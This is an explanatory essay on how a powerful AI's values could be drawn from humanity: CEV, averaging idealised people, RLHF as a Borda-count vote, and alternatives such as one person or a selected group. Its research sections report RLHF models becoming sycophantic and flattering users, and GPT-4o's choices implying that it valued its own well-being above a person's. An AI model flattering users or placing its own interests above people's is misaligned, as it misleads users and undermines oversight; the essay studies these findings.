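This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human minds contain no standard higher than human behaviour. But it doesn't show that the higher standard would prevail. A burglar who is outraged when somebody burgles his own house understands what is wrong with burglary. He may still prefer to keep burgling and have no wish to be a different sort of person. For idealisation to work, enough people must have the higher standard and also want it to control their other desires.

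Yudkowsky worried about this himself. He thought most people wish they were better, since the wish seems to exist in every culture. But he called this intuition worthless as evidence, because ordinary people rarely appear in history books and everyone likes to pass on stories of kindness. In his scenario where only 20% of people care about being nice, that minority might account for all the famous examples.

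Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting for hell. But besides permitting the torture of created minds, they might exclude the 20% from the procedure or make sure that the 20% grew up as selfish as everyone else, which would leave nobody in the procedure to object.

Experiments suggest that 20% is too low a figure for everyday kindness. Most people in the 125-country study cooperated with a stranger, but the stranger was from their own country. For the created minds, the relevant number is how many people would care, after reflection, about beings they would never meet and who could do nothing for them, and nobody has measured it.

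Yudkowsky didn't want the builders to rule out the bad case in advance, but he guessed that the successor CEV selected would have a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound all later systems forever. His guess is reassuring only if most people turn out to be nice, which is in doubt.

That leaves the builders, or the judge they appoint, with an off switch, but they may find it hard to know when to use it. Yudkowsky was sure that something about even a good future would horrify people today. Modern America would have horrified many Americans of 1800, and he thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A future with tortured minds is presumably an easy case. In harder cases, a judge couldn't tell from disgust alone whether human values had improved or decayed.

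### Whether idealised people would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that people have a moral reason to do something only if everyone would want it done in those circumstances once they were fully rational. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they have made their desires as coherent and unified as they can. Smith expects that such people would agree about what they want done. His evidence is that moral argument changes minds, as it did over slavery, and that lasting disagreements often involve somebody who defers to authority instead of thinking freely. He accepts that fully rational people might not agree, in which case there would be no moral reasons of the kind he describes.

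In a 1999 article, Gibbard gave the counterexample of an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula already knows the facts and his reasoning is perfect, so the first steps of idealisation don't change him. The step that gives people the character they want doesn't change him either, because he has no wish to be kinder.

Gibbard takes a general point from the philosopher G. E. Moore: two people can agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about morality, for example about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Whoever is wrong need not be ignorant, illogical or confused about the meaning of words.

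The philosopher Sharon Street defended the possibility of such people in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his own pain as much as anyone does, unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this clearly irrational. Street replies that people find the man irrational because they don't take seriously how different from them he would have to be. She argues that if his values fit together, he makes no mistake by his own standards. She says the same of Gibbard's Caligula.

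A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), repeats Street's observation that if the man starts to care about the pain at midnight, when Tuesday begins, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. Idealisation could help such a man because he will predictably regret his choice, but it couldn't help one who never regretted it.

The imaginary case of a coherent Caligula shows that idealisation doesn't have to remove cruelty, but not how often it would fail to do so in real people, who are much less consistent. Most cruel people also want friends and respect, and many love somebody, so reflection could expose conflicts between their cruelty and their other desires. Whether they would usually resolve those conflicts in favour of kindness is a question about psychology.

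Idealisation also can't be wrong if "right" means whatever it produces. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* considers the view that moral truth is whatever someone would accept at the end of reflection. On that view, if reflection ended at "maximize bricks!", that would be the right goal, and the reflection would not have gone wrong. Builders who define a good outcome as whatever the idealised human wants would have no grounds for objecting to that result.

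### Whether one person can judge every life

David Sobel and Connie Rosati question whether an idealised person could reach a single verdict. They are criticising theories according to which the best life for someone is the one they would choose for themselves if they were fully informed.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel points out that an ideal Fred would have to know what each of his possible lives is like from the inside. Some of those lives depend on ignorance, since growing up in an isolated religious community feels different to a boy who knows nothing else than to one who remembers a hundred other lives. If ideal Fred tries the lives one after another, his memories of the earlier ones will change how the later ones feel. He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that this would give him a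 single fixed point of view for comparing them. Sobel also worries that ideal Fred might see ordinary Fred's life the way most people see life after severe brain damage, and decide that ordinary Fred would be better off dead.

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem about personality. A timid person can't fully appreciate a bold person's life without becoming bolder. If Fred took on every temperament he needed to appreciate every life, he might have no settled character left to choose with. The real Fred could also reasonably ask why he should accept advice from someone so unlike him.

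These objections matter less for narrow questions. An AI can probably work out whether Fred would still want to kill Steve without showing Fred every life he might lead. But an AI that reshapes the world needs to compare very different ways of living, most of which no current person has tried. An average human would be especially poorly placed to make these comparisons, because it would have to judge the lives of eight billion people without having lived any of them.

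### Whether small differences would grow

AI theorists often worry that a machine with slightly wrong values would produce a terrible future. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning applies between people.

The worry about machines starts from an idea called the fragility of value. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI whose values lacked a single important part, such as boredom, might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. This kind of failure is possible because two ways of scoring outcomes can agree on ordinary options and disagree completely on extreme ones. An AI that searches every possible outcome for the highest score on one scale may choose one that scores terribly on the other.

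Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
| The same world with a disease cured | 110 | 20 | 90 | −20 |
| A universe of bliss with a little suffering | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | −1,000 |
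| An empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both utilitarians want to cure the disease, and they could campaign together for years without noticing a serious disagreement. But if they could have anything, the classical utilitarian would choose the universe of bliss and the negative utilitarian would choose the empty universe, and each considers the other's choice worse than the present. Carlsmith points out that these people have similar brains and ways of thinking, and often belong to the same online communities.

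Reflection could create such splits by turning loose everyday values into strict principles. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks that moral systems agree about familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people built all of them to fit those cases. In cases further from everyday life, Alexander thinks, their conclusions differ wildly.

If each round of reflection multiplies a small disagreement d by a factor k, the disagreement after t rounds is d × kᵗ. If d is 0.01 and k is 0.9, the disagreement after 50 rounds is about 0.00005. If k is 1.1, it is about 1.2, more than a hundred times its original size. Nobody knows which value of k is closer to the truth, and k could be below 1 for some questions and above 1 for others.

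Carlsmith calls the assumption that people's values converge a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He borrows an argument that Yudkowsky makes about AIs. False beliefs about the world lead to failed predictions, which push everybody towards the same beliefs, but nothing similar pushes them towards the same values.

Selfishness makes agreement harder still. Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, and helping them think more consistently needn't bring them any closer. One hope is that selfish wants have a limit, so that if the AI gave everyone all the food, health and comfort they could use, their concern for others might decide what happened to everything else. Carlsmith considers this another convenient hypothesis. It seems fairly plausible for food and comfort, but less so for status, because not everyone can be admired more than their neighbours.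 A wish for an enemy to suffer might also have no limit.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people's values are worthless to one another. He notes that the reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would have each person distrust everyone else and even their own future self, whose values might shift after reading a good book. He thinks several of the premises are questionable, and that many people with supreme power would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. A reader of the essay also objected that the same logic would make ordinary population growth a threat, since every baby has slightly different values. That is a good reason not to fear different values as such, but a new person doesn't get sole control of the future. If one set of values will decide everything, builders can't assume that people who agree today would still agree after reflection.

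### Reflection from a single starting point

If builders average people before idealising them, only one mind is left to reflect, so the builders no longer see this disagreement even though it still exists.

The case in which 20% of people are nice shows how this could happen. Suppose people's concern for created minds runs from 0 to 1, and reflection moves anyone above 0.5 to 1 and anyone below 0.5 to 0. The nice 20% start at 0.9.

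| Where the other 80% start | Result of idealising each person | Starting point of the average human | Where the average human ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20% at 1, 80% at 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 20% at 1, 80% at 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

In the first row, the average human decides that created minds matter enormously, although four-fifths of humanity would conclude the opposite. In the second, it decides that they don't matter at all. The rows differ only by a tenth of a point in how much the indifferent majority initially cared, and the builders are unlikely to measure caring that accurately. In both rows, the average human is completely settled in its view, and the builders couldn't tell from its answer that humanity is split 80 to 20.

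The first row is a point in favour of averaging first, since averaging saves minds that idealised people might abandon if they voted, but it does so by luck. Smith could treat convergence as evidence because many people would have reached the same view from different starting points, and a single mind's agreement with itself provides no such evidence.

Builders could test the average human by running its reflection many times from slightly different starting points. In the example, this would show how close it is to the dividing line of 0.5. But if 70% of people started at 1 and 30% at 0.2, the average would be 0.76, and small changes would never take it below 0.5. The test would not show that 30% of people would end up at 0 if idealised separately. To discover that, the builders would have to idealise people separately, which they avoided by averaging first.

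### Grounding values in evolution

Yudkowsky's 2001 plan avoided personal differences by relying on traits nearly all humans share. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a more recent forum post, proposes a similar alternative to CEV. It defines human values by the moral intuitions people share because they evolved as a social species. Scientists could study these intuitions directly, without guessing where centuries of reflection might lead.

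Evolution would also help explain when people's intuitions are likely to be wrong. A taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce, but can lead to diabetes now that it is cheap. Similarly, moral intuitions that worked in small groups of hunter-gatherers may mislead people dealing with advanced machines.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* acknowledges that shared intuitions settle only some questions. Nearly everyone opposes exterminating humanity and favours fairness, but many utility functions fit those views. An AI could use the intuitions to rule out the worst outcomes, but it would need something else to choose among the rest.

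Shared human nature seems to include some ways to control hostility. Gibbard suggests that people evolved resentment and guilt together with the ability to talk each other out of them. A person who sees someone else take the piece of cake he wanted may feel a flash of resentment, then reason that the other person had as much right to it. If he complains anyway, his friends may correct him. But people also share a taste for revenge and a preference for their own group, and these have evolutionary explanations too.

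Created minds are a serious problem for this approach. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, so extending it to an AI that people built is a mistake. It makes an exception for copies of human minds, which have an evolved nature. Under this rule, the victims in Yudkowsky's scenario might count for nothing unless they were copied from people. If they did count for nothing, the theory of error would treat the kindness of the 20% as the error.

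### Evolution as a reason for doubt

Other philosophers think the evolutionary origin of people's values is a reason to trust them less. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they were once given a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but they no longer have any good reason to hold it. Similarly, if natural selection shaped people's values to help them reproduce, and not to track what is right, learning this should lower their confidence in those values.

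Street and Richard Joyce have used arguments of this kind against moral beliefs in general, while other philosophers have used them against particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves, which undermines the belief that they are right to do so. They don't think this argument undermines concern for everyone's good, because natural selection would be unlikely to produce such concern. Others have tried to debunk the desire for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than animals.

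If these narrower arguments are right, learning about evolution could itself make an idealised person less selfish, less vengeful and kinder to pigs. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI that had learned to reject favouritism towards its own group might also reject the importance of friends and family. The most ambitious version of the argument undermines every value, including those the builders would use to choose a better target.

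Dale and Saad stress that all these arguments are very controversial. But the builders can't ignore them, because idealised people would know about evolution and might change their minds whether or not the arguments are sound. Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own attitudes, so she doesn't conclude that nothing matters, but she also can't say that the coherent Caligula is making a mistake.

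The debunking argument is a particular problem for an average human built from traits that almost everyone shares, because those are the traits evolution is most likely to explain. Nearly all parents care more about their own children than about strangers' children. Natural selection would have produced that agreement whether or not they were right.

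## What AI systems trained on pooled human judgements show

Companies train AI systems on the pooled judgements of many people. A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of human writing. Its developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make its answers closer to what people prefer.

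The people who give this feedback are whoever the developers hire or can ask, so they aren't a representative sample of humanity. They also answer with the knowledge and character they already have, without extra knowledge or the character they wish they had. RLHF can therefore show how pooling affects real judgements and whether a machine learns the pooled result, but not what idealised people would want.

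### From comparisons to a single reward

In RLHF, people called raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with high scores. If r(a) is the reward for answer a, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

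P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training looks for the rewards that best fit the raters' choices.

The formula has no term for who the rater is. Suppose 70 of 100 raters always prefer a and the other 30 always prefer b. The best-fitting lead for a is 0.85, the same as if all 100 raters were unsure and each chose a over b 70% of the time. The reward model therefore represents a divided public as one hesitant person, which is a form of averaging, and the language model learns to favour a with everybody.

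### The voting rule inside the reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, which averages rankings by points (with three options, 2 for each first place and 1 for each second). The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

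| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B wins, although most raters prefer A. Fitting the formula to the same raters' preferences gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, which predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The prediction is wrong because each answer has only one score, and B's has to be high enough to reflect that every rater prefers B to C.

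This result is benign, by the raters' own judgement, if A is a joke that 60 people love and 40 find insulting, while B is a joke that everybody enjoys. But the result violates one of Arrow's conditions because it depends on C. Without C in the comparisons, A would have won by 60 to 40. Developers can therefore change which answer wins by changing which bad answers they include.

Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, so their favourite, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have a reason to do this.

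Pooling is more dangerous when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose including the information makes each of 80 well-off students worse off by 1 unit and each of 20 poorer students better off by 50. The average student gains 9.2 units, but 80% of the raters prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

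More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the raters would make the same choices even if each poorer student gained only 1 unit. In that case, students would lose 0.6 units on average, and leaving the information out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. The reward does match that ranking if the differences between raters behave like random noise of the same kind for every answer. So RLHF handles scattered differences between raters fairly well, but it can miss a need concentrated in a few people.

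Ignoring how strongly raters feel can also be an advantage. A Borda count in effect replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the share of other answers that the rater likes less, so nobody can dominate the result by having very strong preferences. This limits a sadist's influence, but it is also why the rule fails the poorer students. The range and variance rules involve the same trade-off.

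Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where raters disagree. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. On trick questions designed to get harmful answers out of chatbots, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time. A model trained on both preferred it 25.1% of the time, because pooling had diluted the objection to harmful answers. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its estimated range, the best version preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful ones. Scoring answers this way gives serious objections more weight, but somebody has to decide how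 much, and unreasonable objections get the extra weight too.

### Whether raters' answers are preferences

Averaging raters' answers makes sense only if the answers express something the raters want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some issues, people asked the same survey question months apart gave almost random answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Raters may do the same when a company asks them to score a routine greeting. They may also make up a preference on the spot, or disagree only because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting.

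Ghafouri and colleagues found that careless answers lean in particular directions, so they don't cancel out in an average as random errors mostly would. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, because removing any group of raters would change some close verdicts, and inconsistent raters may also have different values from everyone else. But the size of the change suggests that the averages developers use partly reflect how they asked the questions.

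Such answers are also a poor starting point for idealisation, because a random click doesn't reflect any underlying wish that an AI could discover. Fred's request for box A, by contrast, was mistaken but came from a real wish for the diamond.

### What trained models seem to value

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of finished models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the earth, and had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time. They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and looked for utilities that would explain the choices.

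Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. The preferences of larger models were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlap in the models' training text.

Some of the preferences were alarming. The researchers estimated how much OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o valued lives in different countries. Its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also seemed to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

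The ratio of ten to one sounds more precise than it is. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten lives and saving a hundred has a small a, so even a slight preference between countries produces an enormous exchange rate. The ratio may therefore reflect indifference to numbers as much as contempt for Americans.

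Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose had created the result. They asked GPT-4o about pairs of countries using a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries again. Their scoring differed from Mazeika and colleagues', so they didn't repeat the exchange-rate calculation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences when they had the option.

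The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values lives equally. A person who says all lives are equal may still favour some people when choosing whom to save, and developers train models to give answers that people find acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that an indifferent model tends to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, so its choices average out to 50–50 when the question is asked in both orders. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4o leans towards some countries when it has to choose, but says it has no preference when it can give a neutral answer. If a hospital let such a model allocate scarce medicine, even a weak leaning could matter.

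Newer models also look less coherent under a harder test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should never be less likely to choose a more desirable version than a less desirable one. For instance, if it prefers protecting a forest to building a museum, it should also prefer protecting the forest more thoroughly to building the museum.

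Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences avoided a reversal, even though the models picked the better of two versions about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. Coherence did not steadily increase with model size, but it rose in all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when the model could reason before answering, from 25.3% to 58.2% in the smallest. The models were least coherent about personal freedom and religion, on which people disagree a great deal.

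The test is strict because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, even though most of the sequences rose overall. It is also lenient, since a model that made the same choice at every step would pass. Even so, it shows that a model can differ from the target it was trained on. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking can't be circular, but the language model trained on those numbers can still make inconsistent choices.

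Neither set of experiments measures what an average human values. Raters mostly compare a chatbot's answers, and nobody asked them to weigh Japanese lives against American ones. If the models' preferences come mainly from the text they learned from, as Mazeika and colleagues suspect, those preferences reflect people roughly in proportion to how much they write and how often others copy their writing.

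### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a group. They took inspiration from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a difficult issue and try to reach agreement. Instead of using real citizens, they had a large language model play six Americans for each question, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from census data. Each simulated American cast a vote, and the researchers trained a smaller model to match the share of votes for each option.

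Training raised the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%, and visibly reduced its political bias. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give an AI a chosen target, because the method was fairly simple and the change was large. But the questions covered only 373 outcomes, so each appeared in about 68 questions on average. The test mostly measured whether the model could make new comparisons between familiar outcomes, which is much easier than applying the assembly's values to a world nobody has imagined.

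The assembly was a poor stand-in for the public. Its members voted without talking to one another, which might have improved their views. The researchers told them to take their personal "biases and beliefs" into account, which is nearly the opposite of idealisation. They also made each member a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, and told the Democrats not to be far left and the Republicans not to be moderate. These instructions may have been an attempt to correct the larger model's leanings, but they gave the researchers some influence over the average.

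### A floor instead of an average

In their June 2026 position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan say they think pooling people's preferences is the wrong aim even if developers do it well. They argue that people's preferences often produce societies that the same people would like to escape.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. People say they want an AI to be accurate and honest, but raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. Models trained on those ratings become sycophantic, which means they flatter users and endorse their mistakes. Because many raters share this weakness, averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. Hiring more careful raters helps only up to a point, since a rater who can't check a legal or medical answer may reward it for sounding confident.

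Kazeev and Phan also cite surveys of what people accept. UNICEF has estimated that around 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. An AI that reproduced local opinion would help people arrange bribes where bribery is normal, which would help the practice persist.

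These figures count how many people hold a view, not how strongly they hold it or how much it hurts others. An average of everyone's utilities, including children's, might oppose hitting children, because children presumably dislike being hit more than parents value hitting them. The evidence is therefore stronger against copying each society's majority than against averaging utilities, though the flattery example applies to both.

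Kazeev and Phan propose replacing pooled preferences with a minimum standard that no user or culture could lower. The AI's objective would be competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem. It would have to do this while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and refuse if it couldn't. They require honesty because an AI that pursued only results would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. These requirements are less absolute in practice. For example, the AI could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

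Above the floor, the AI could adapt to people by following local customs on language, dates and food, and by presenting the range of reasonable views on questions such as how to weigh growth against conservation. This keeps part of what researchers call pluralistic alignment, the attempt to represent different values instead of averaging them into one. Kazeev and Phan reject another form of it, in which a model reproduces each opinion as often as it occurs in the population, because such a model would express misogyny as often as the population does.

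Critics may say that the floor itself comes from one culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence of it belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part can be tested by something other than popularity. A claim can be checked against the facts, a plan against its results, and an AI's answer against its own estimate of what is true. This works less well for lawfulness, because they define the rule of law as predictable rules that apply to everyone, and a cruel law can be predictable. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would tell parents about the harm hitting does, but accuracy can't establish that this harm matters more than obedience. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, which leaves open whose values set those limits.

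CEV defines the right answer as what idealised people would want. Kazeev and Phan instead base the floor on the claim that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, competent help, honesty and predictable rules. Accuracy and competence correspond to Yudkowsky's "knew more" and "thought faster", and developers can test for them today without extrapolating what anyone would want. Honesty and lawfulness could conflict with CEV. For example, if idealised people approved of a comforting lie, an AI following CEV would tell it even though the floor forbids lying.

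The floor is useful for almost any goal, including bad ones, which also limits what it can do. Suppose a town passes a law to confine anyone who carries a mild infection, and applies it to everybody. An AI could find the carriers competently, report the facts accurately, tell the carriers honestly what will happen and obey the law, so the floor would prevent it from lying to them but not from helping to lock them up.

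## The average compared with one person, a chosen group and everyone

Builders who reject the average human still have to choose some target. They could use one person's idealised preferences, and either name that person or draw one by lot. They could use only the kindest few per cent of people, carry out each person's wishes separately, or follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and look for agreement among everyone. By the standards of the people who would live with the AI, the options compare roughly like this:

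| Target | Likely result | Worst case | Minorities | Fairness | Reason to fight over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Decent, with typical faults | A fault that nearly everyone shares | Depend on the typical person's tolerance | Favours nobody by name | Some, over whom to include and how to average |
| One named person | Depends on the person | A tyrant | Depend on one person's goodwill | Poor | Very strong |
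| One person drawn by lot | Typical, but unpredictable | A sadist | Depend on one person's goodwill | Equal chances, unequal results | Weak, if people trust the draw |
| Kindest few per cent | Probably better than average | Shared blind spots or a rigged test | Safer from cruelty than from meddling | Most people have no say | Strong, over the test |
| Each person separately | Good for capable adults | Private cruelty that nobody can stop | Safe from other people | Equal shares | Some, over the shares |
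| CEV | Good if idealised people are kind and agree | A cruel majority | Safe if strong objections count | Everyone counts | Weak, at least in theory |

### One person

Using one person is much simpler than using everyone, because the builders have to model one brain instead of eight billion and don't need a common scale for different people's preferences or a rule for combining them. But Yudkowsky thought a population's idealised views might be easier to predict than an individual's, so extrapolating one person may take less work and still give a less certain answer.

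A kind person would also take everyone else into account. In the discussion below *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a forum post by Wei Dai about cheating CEV, one reader advises an AI's builders to use their own preferences. The reader argues that builders who are tempted to include everyone must already want other people to get what those people want, so an AI that acts for the builders will serve others too. Another reader replies with the case of Bob, a fundamentalist who wants the AI to create a hell and throw the first reader into it. The first reader then narrows the claim to say that people should get what they want in ways that conflict as little as possible with what others want. That rule is sensible, but Bob doesn't share it, so the outcome depends on whose preferences the AI is given.

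Even someone who cares about others may approve of an option that harms everyone else. Suppose Fred values the average welfare of all other people exactly as much as his own. One option would give him 10 extra units and take 1 unit from every other person. He values the option at 10 − 1 = 9, so he approves of it, even though it would leave eight billion people worse off. An AI that averaged everyone's preferences would reject it by a wide margin. Fred's mistake, if it is one, is that his concern for strangers doesn't grow with the number of strangers.

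The ranking of one person against everyone also depends on whether idealisation works. One forum writer complained that an AI following humanity's average preferences would ban homosexuality and take away women's legal rights. A reader replied that he would trust CEV over any individual, provided it worked as described. But if the AI had to act on people's present opinions, he would feel safer with one careful, educated person in charge than with a worldwide vote on everything. Minorities that most people currently dislike have good reason to agree with him, as long as the person in charge doesn't share that dislike.

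The main objection to using a named person as the target is that the whole future would depend on one person's character, under a temptation that nobody has ever faced. Whoever makes the choice will also tend to pick themselves or a friend, and may sincerely believe that this is the best candidate.

Drawing a name by lot prevents this favouritism, but the person drawn could still have a bad character. The draw would have a 1.2% to 4.5% chance of picking a psychopath, based on prevalence estimates by Sanz-García and colleagues. Most people would be far better choices, but the builders can draw only once.

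Drawing 1,000 people and averaging their preferences nearly removes this risk. If the draw is fair, the sample's average will typically differ from humanity's by only about 3% as much as a single person's preferences do. Sampling therefore gives almost the same target as averaging everyone, with the same shared faults, for much less work. Tiny minorities lose the most, because a group that makes up one in 100,000 people has only about a 1% chance of having any member in the sample.

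### What a selfish builder gives up by including everyone

One forum writer argues that even a selfish builder has little reason to make an AI friendly only to himself rather than to everyone. The writer ranks four outcomes from worst to best for such a builder: an AI that is friendly to nobody, no AI at all, an AI that is friendly to everyone, and an AI that is friendly only to him. The builder gains little from the last step because most human wants are compatible and require few resources compared with what a superintelligence could provide.

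Trying for the last step also adds risk. The code that separates the builder from everyone else could have bugs. He would struggle to recruit help, and other people might try to stop him. If he died or suffered brain damage before the AI was finished, it might not be friendly to anyone.

Suppose the builder values an AI for himself alone at 100, an AI for everyone at 99 and a disaster at 0. If he has a 50% chance of succeeding with the AI for everyone, its expected value to him is 49.5. The AI for himself alone is a worse choice if pursuing it lowers his chance of success to 49%, because its expected value is then 49.

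The argument fails for people whose wants have no limit or depend on other people having less. A narcissist who wants the whole world to adore him might value an AI for everyone at only 40. He would prefer to work for himself if that gave him a chance of success above 20%. Another forum writer points out that the AI may also be too weak to satisfy everyone for some time after its launch. During that period, its builders might reward their helpers with extra influence over it, and investors may expect the same.

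Where the argument holds, it supports including everyone but not averaging them, since a selfish builder would lose just as little under CEV.

### The kindest few per cent

A builder who worries about humanity's typical faults might include only unusually good people. One forum writer proposed Nobel laureates, excluding winners of the peace prize. These laureates are few enough to study closely, and similar enough that their wishes should conflict less than those of eight billion people. The writer also thought they were more likely than humanity as a whole to become kind on reflection.

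Readers objected that Nobel prizes reward intelligence, which idealisation would supply anyway, and that doing great science is weak evidence of good moral character. A group of similar people with large egos could also share serious faults that averaging wouldn't cancel. William F. Buckley similarly said he would sooner be governed by the first 2,000 people in the Boston telephone directory than by Harvard's 2,000 faculty members.

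Selecting directly for kindness avoids the first objection but requires a test. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.5 with real kindness, and both follow a bell curve. The top 1% of scorers would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the test, but only about 1.3 in real kindness. That is still a large improvement over the average person. The improvement would shrink if people knew that the test decided who controlled the AI, because ruthless people would have the strongest reason to fake kindness.

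Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of giving extra weight to wise and kind people, because it takes the vote away from others. If programmers define wisdom and kindness themselves, he thought, they are taking over the world by proxy. He also argued that if the best people weren't good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and it could just as well extrapolate everyone. Yet one of his fallbacks for CEV was an imaginary civilisation of very nice people. He seems to have thought that selection was acceptable only after an honest attempt to include everyone had failed.

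### Giving each person their own wish

Another way to avoid combining people is to let the AI carry out each person's idealised wishes in that person's own part of the world. One forum writer asked why people with very different values should compromise if they don't have to, and suggested putting psychopaths in simulated worlds where they couldn't hurt anyone.

This protects minorities well, since nobody can outvote them at home. It works less well for things people have to share, such as the planet's temperature. It also prevents even a kind majority from forbidding the private torture that Yudkowsky feared a selfish majority would permit.

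Yudkowsky thought that following each person's wishes separately might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. Somebody has to decide who counts as an individual, how to divide the world between individuals and what they may do to one another. If the AI starts with separate wishes, nobody can later change those rules without overriding somebody, so the programmers' mistakes would last forever. He called this a one-way hatch, because a collective could decide to split up but separate individuals couldn't decide to become a collective.

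Yudkowsky gave the example of a six-month-old baby, who has no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated the baby's volition might turn the baby into something very clever that was never recognisably human, which would horrify most parents. Yudkowsky admitted that a later civilisation might side with the baby, but he didn't want the programmers to settle the question in advance. Starting from an average human avoids this problem, because a typical mind would presumably want babies to grow up, but it creates a similar problem for adults whose wishes are far from typical.

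### Why Yudkowsky started from everyone

Yudkowsky described CEV as an attempt "not to be a jerk". He thought programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, though their choice of starting point would inevitably influence the result.

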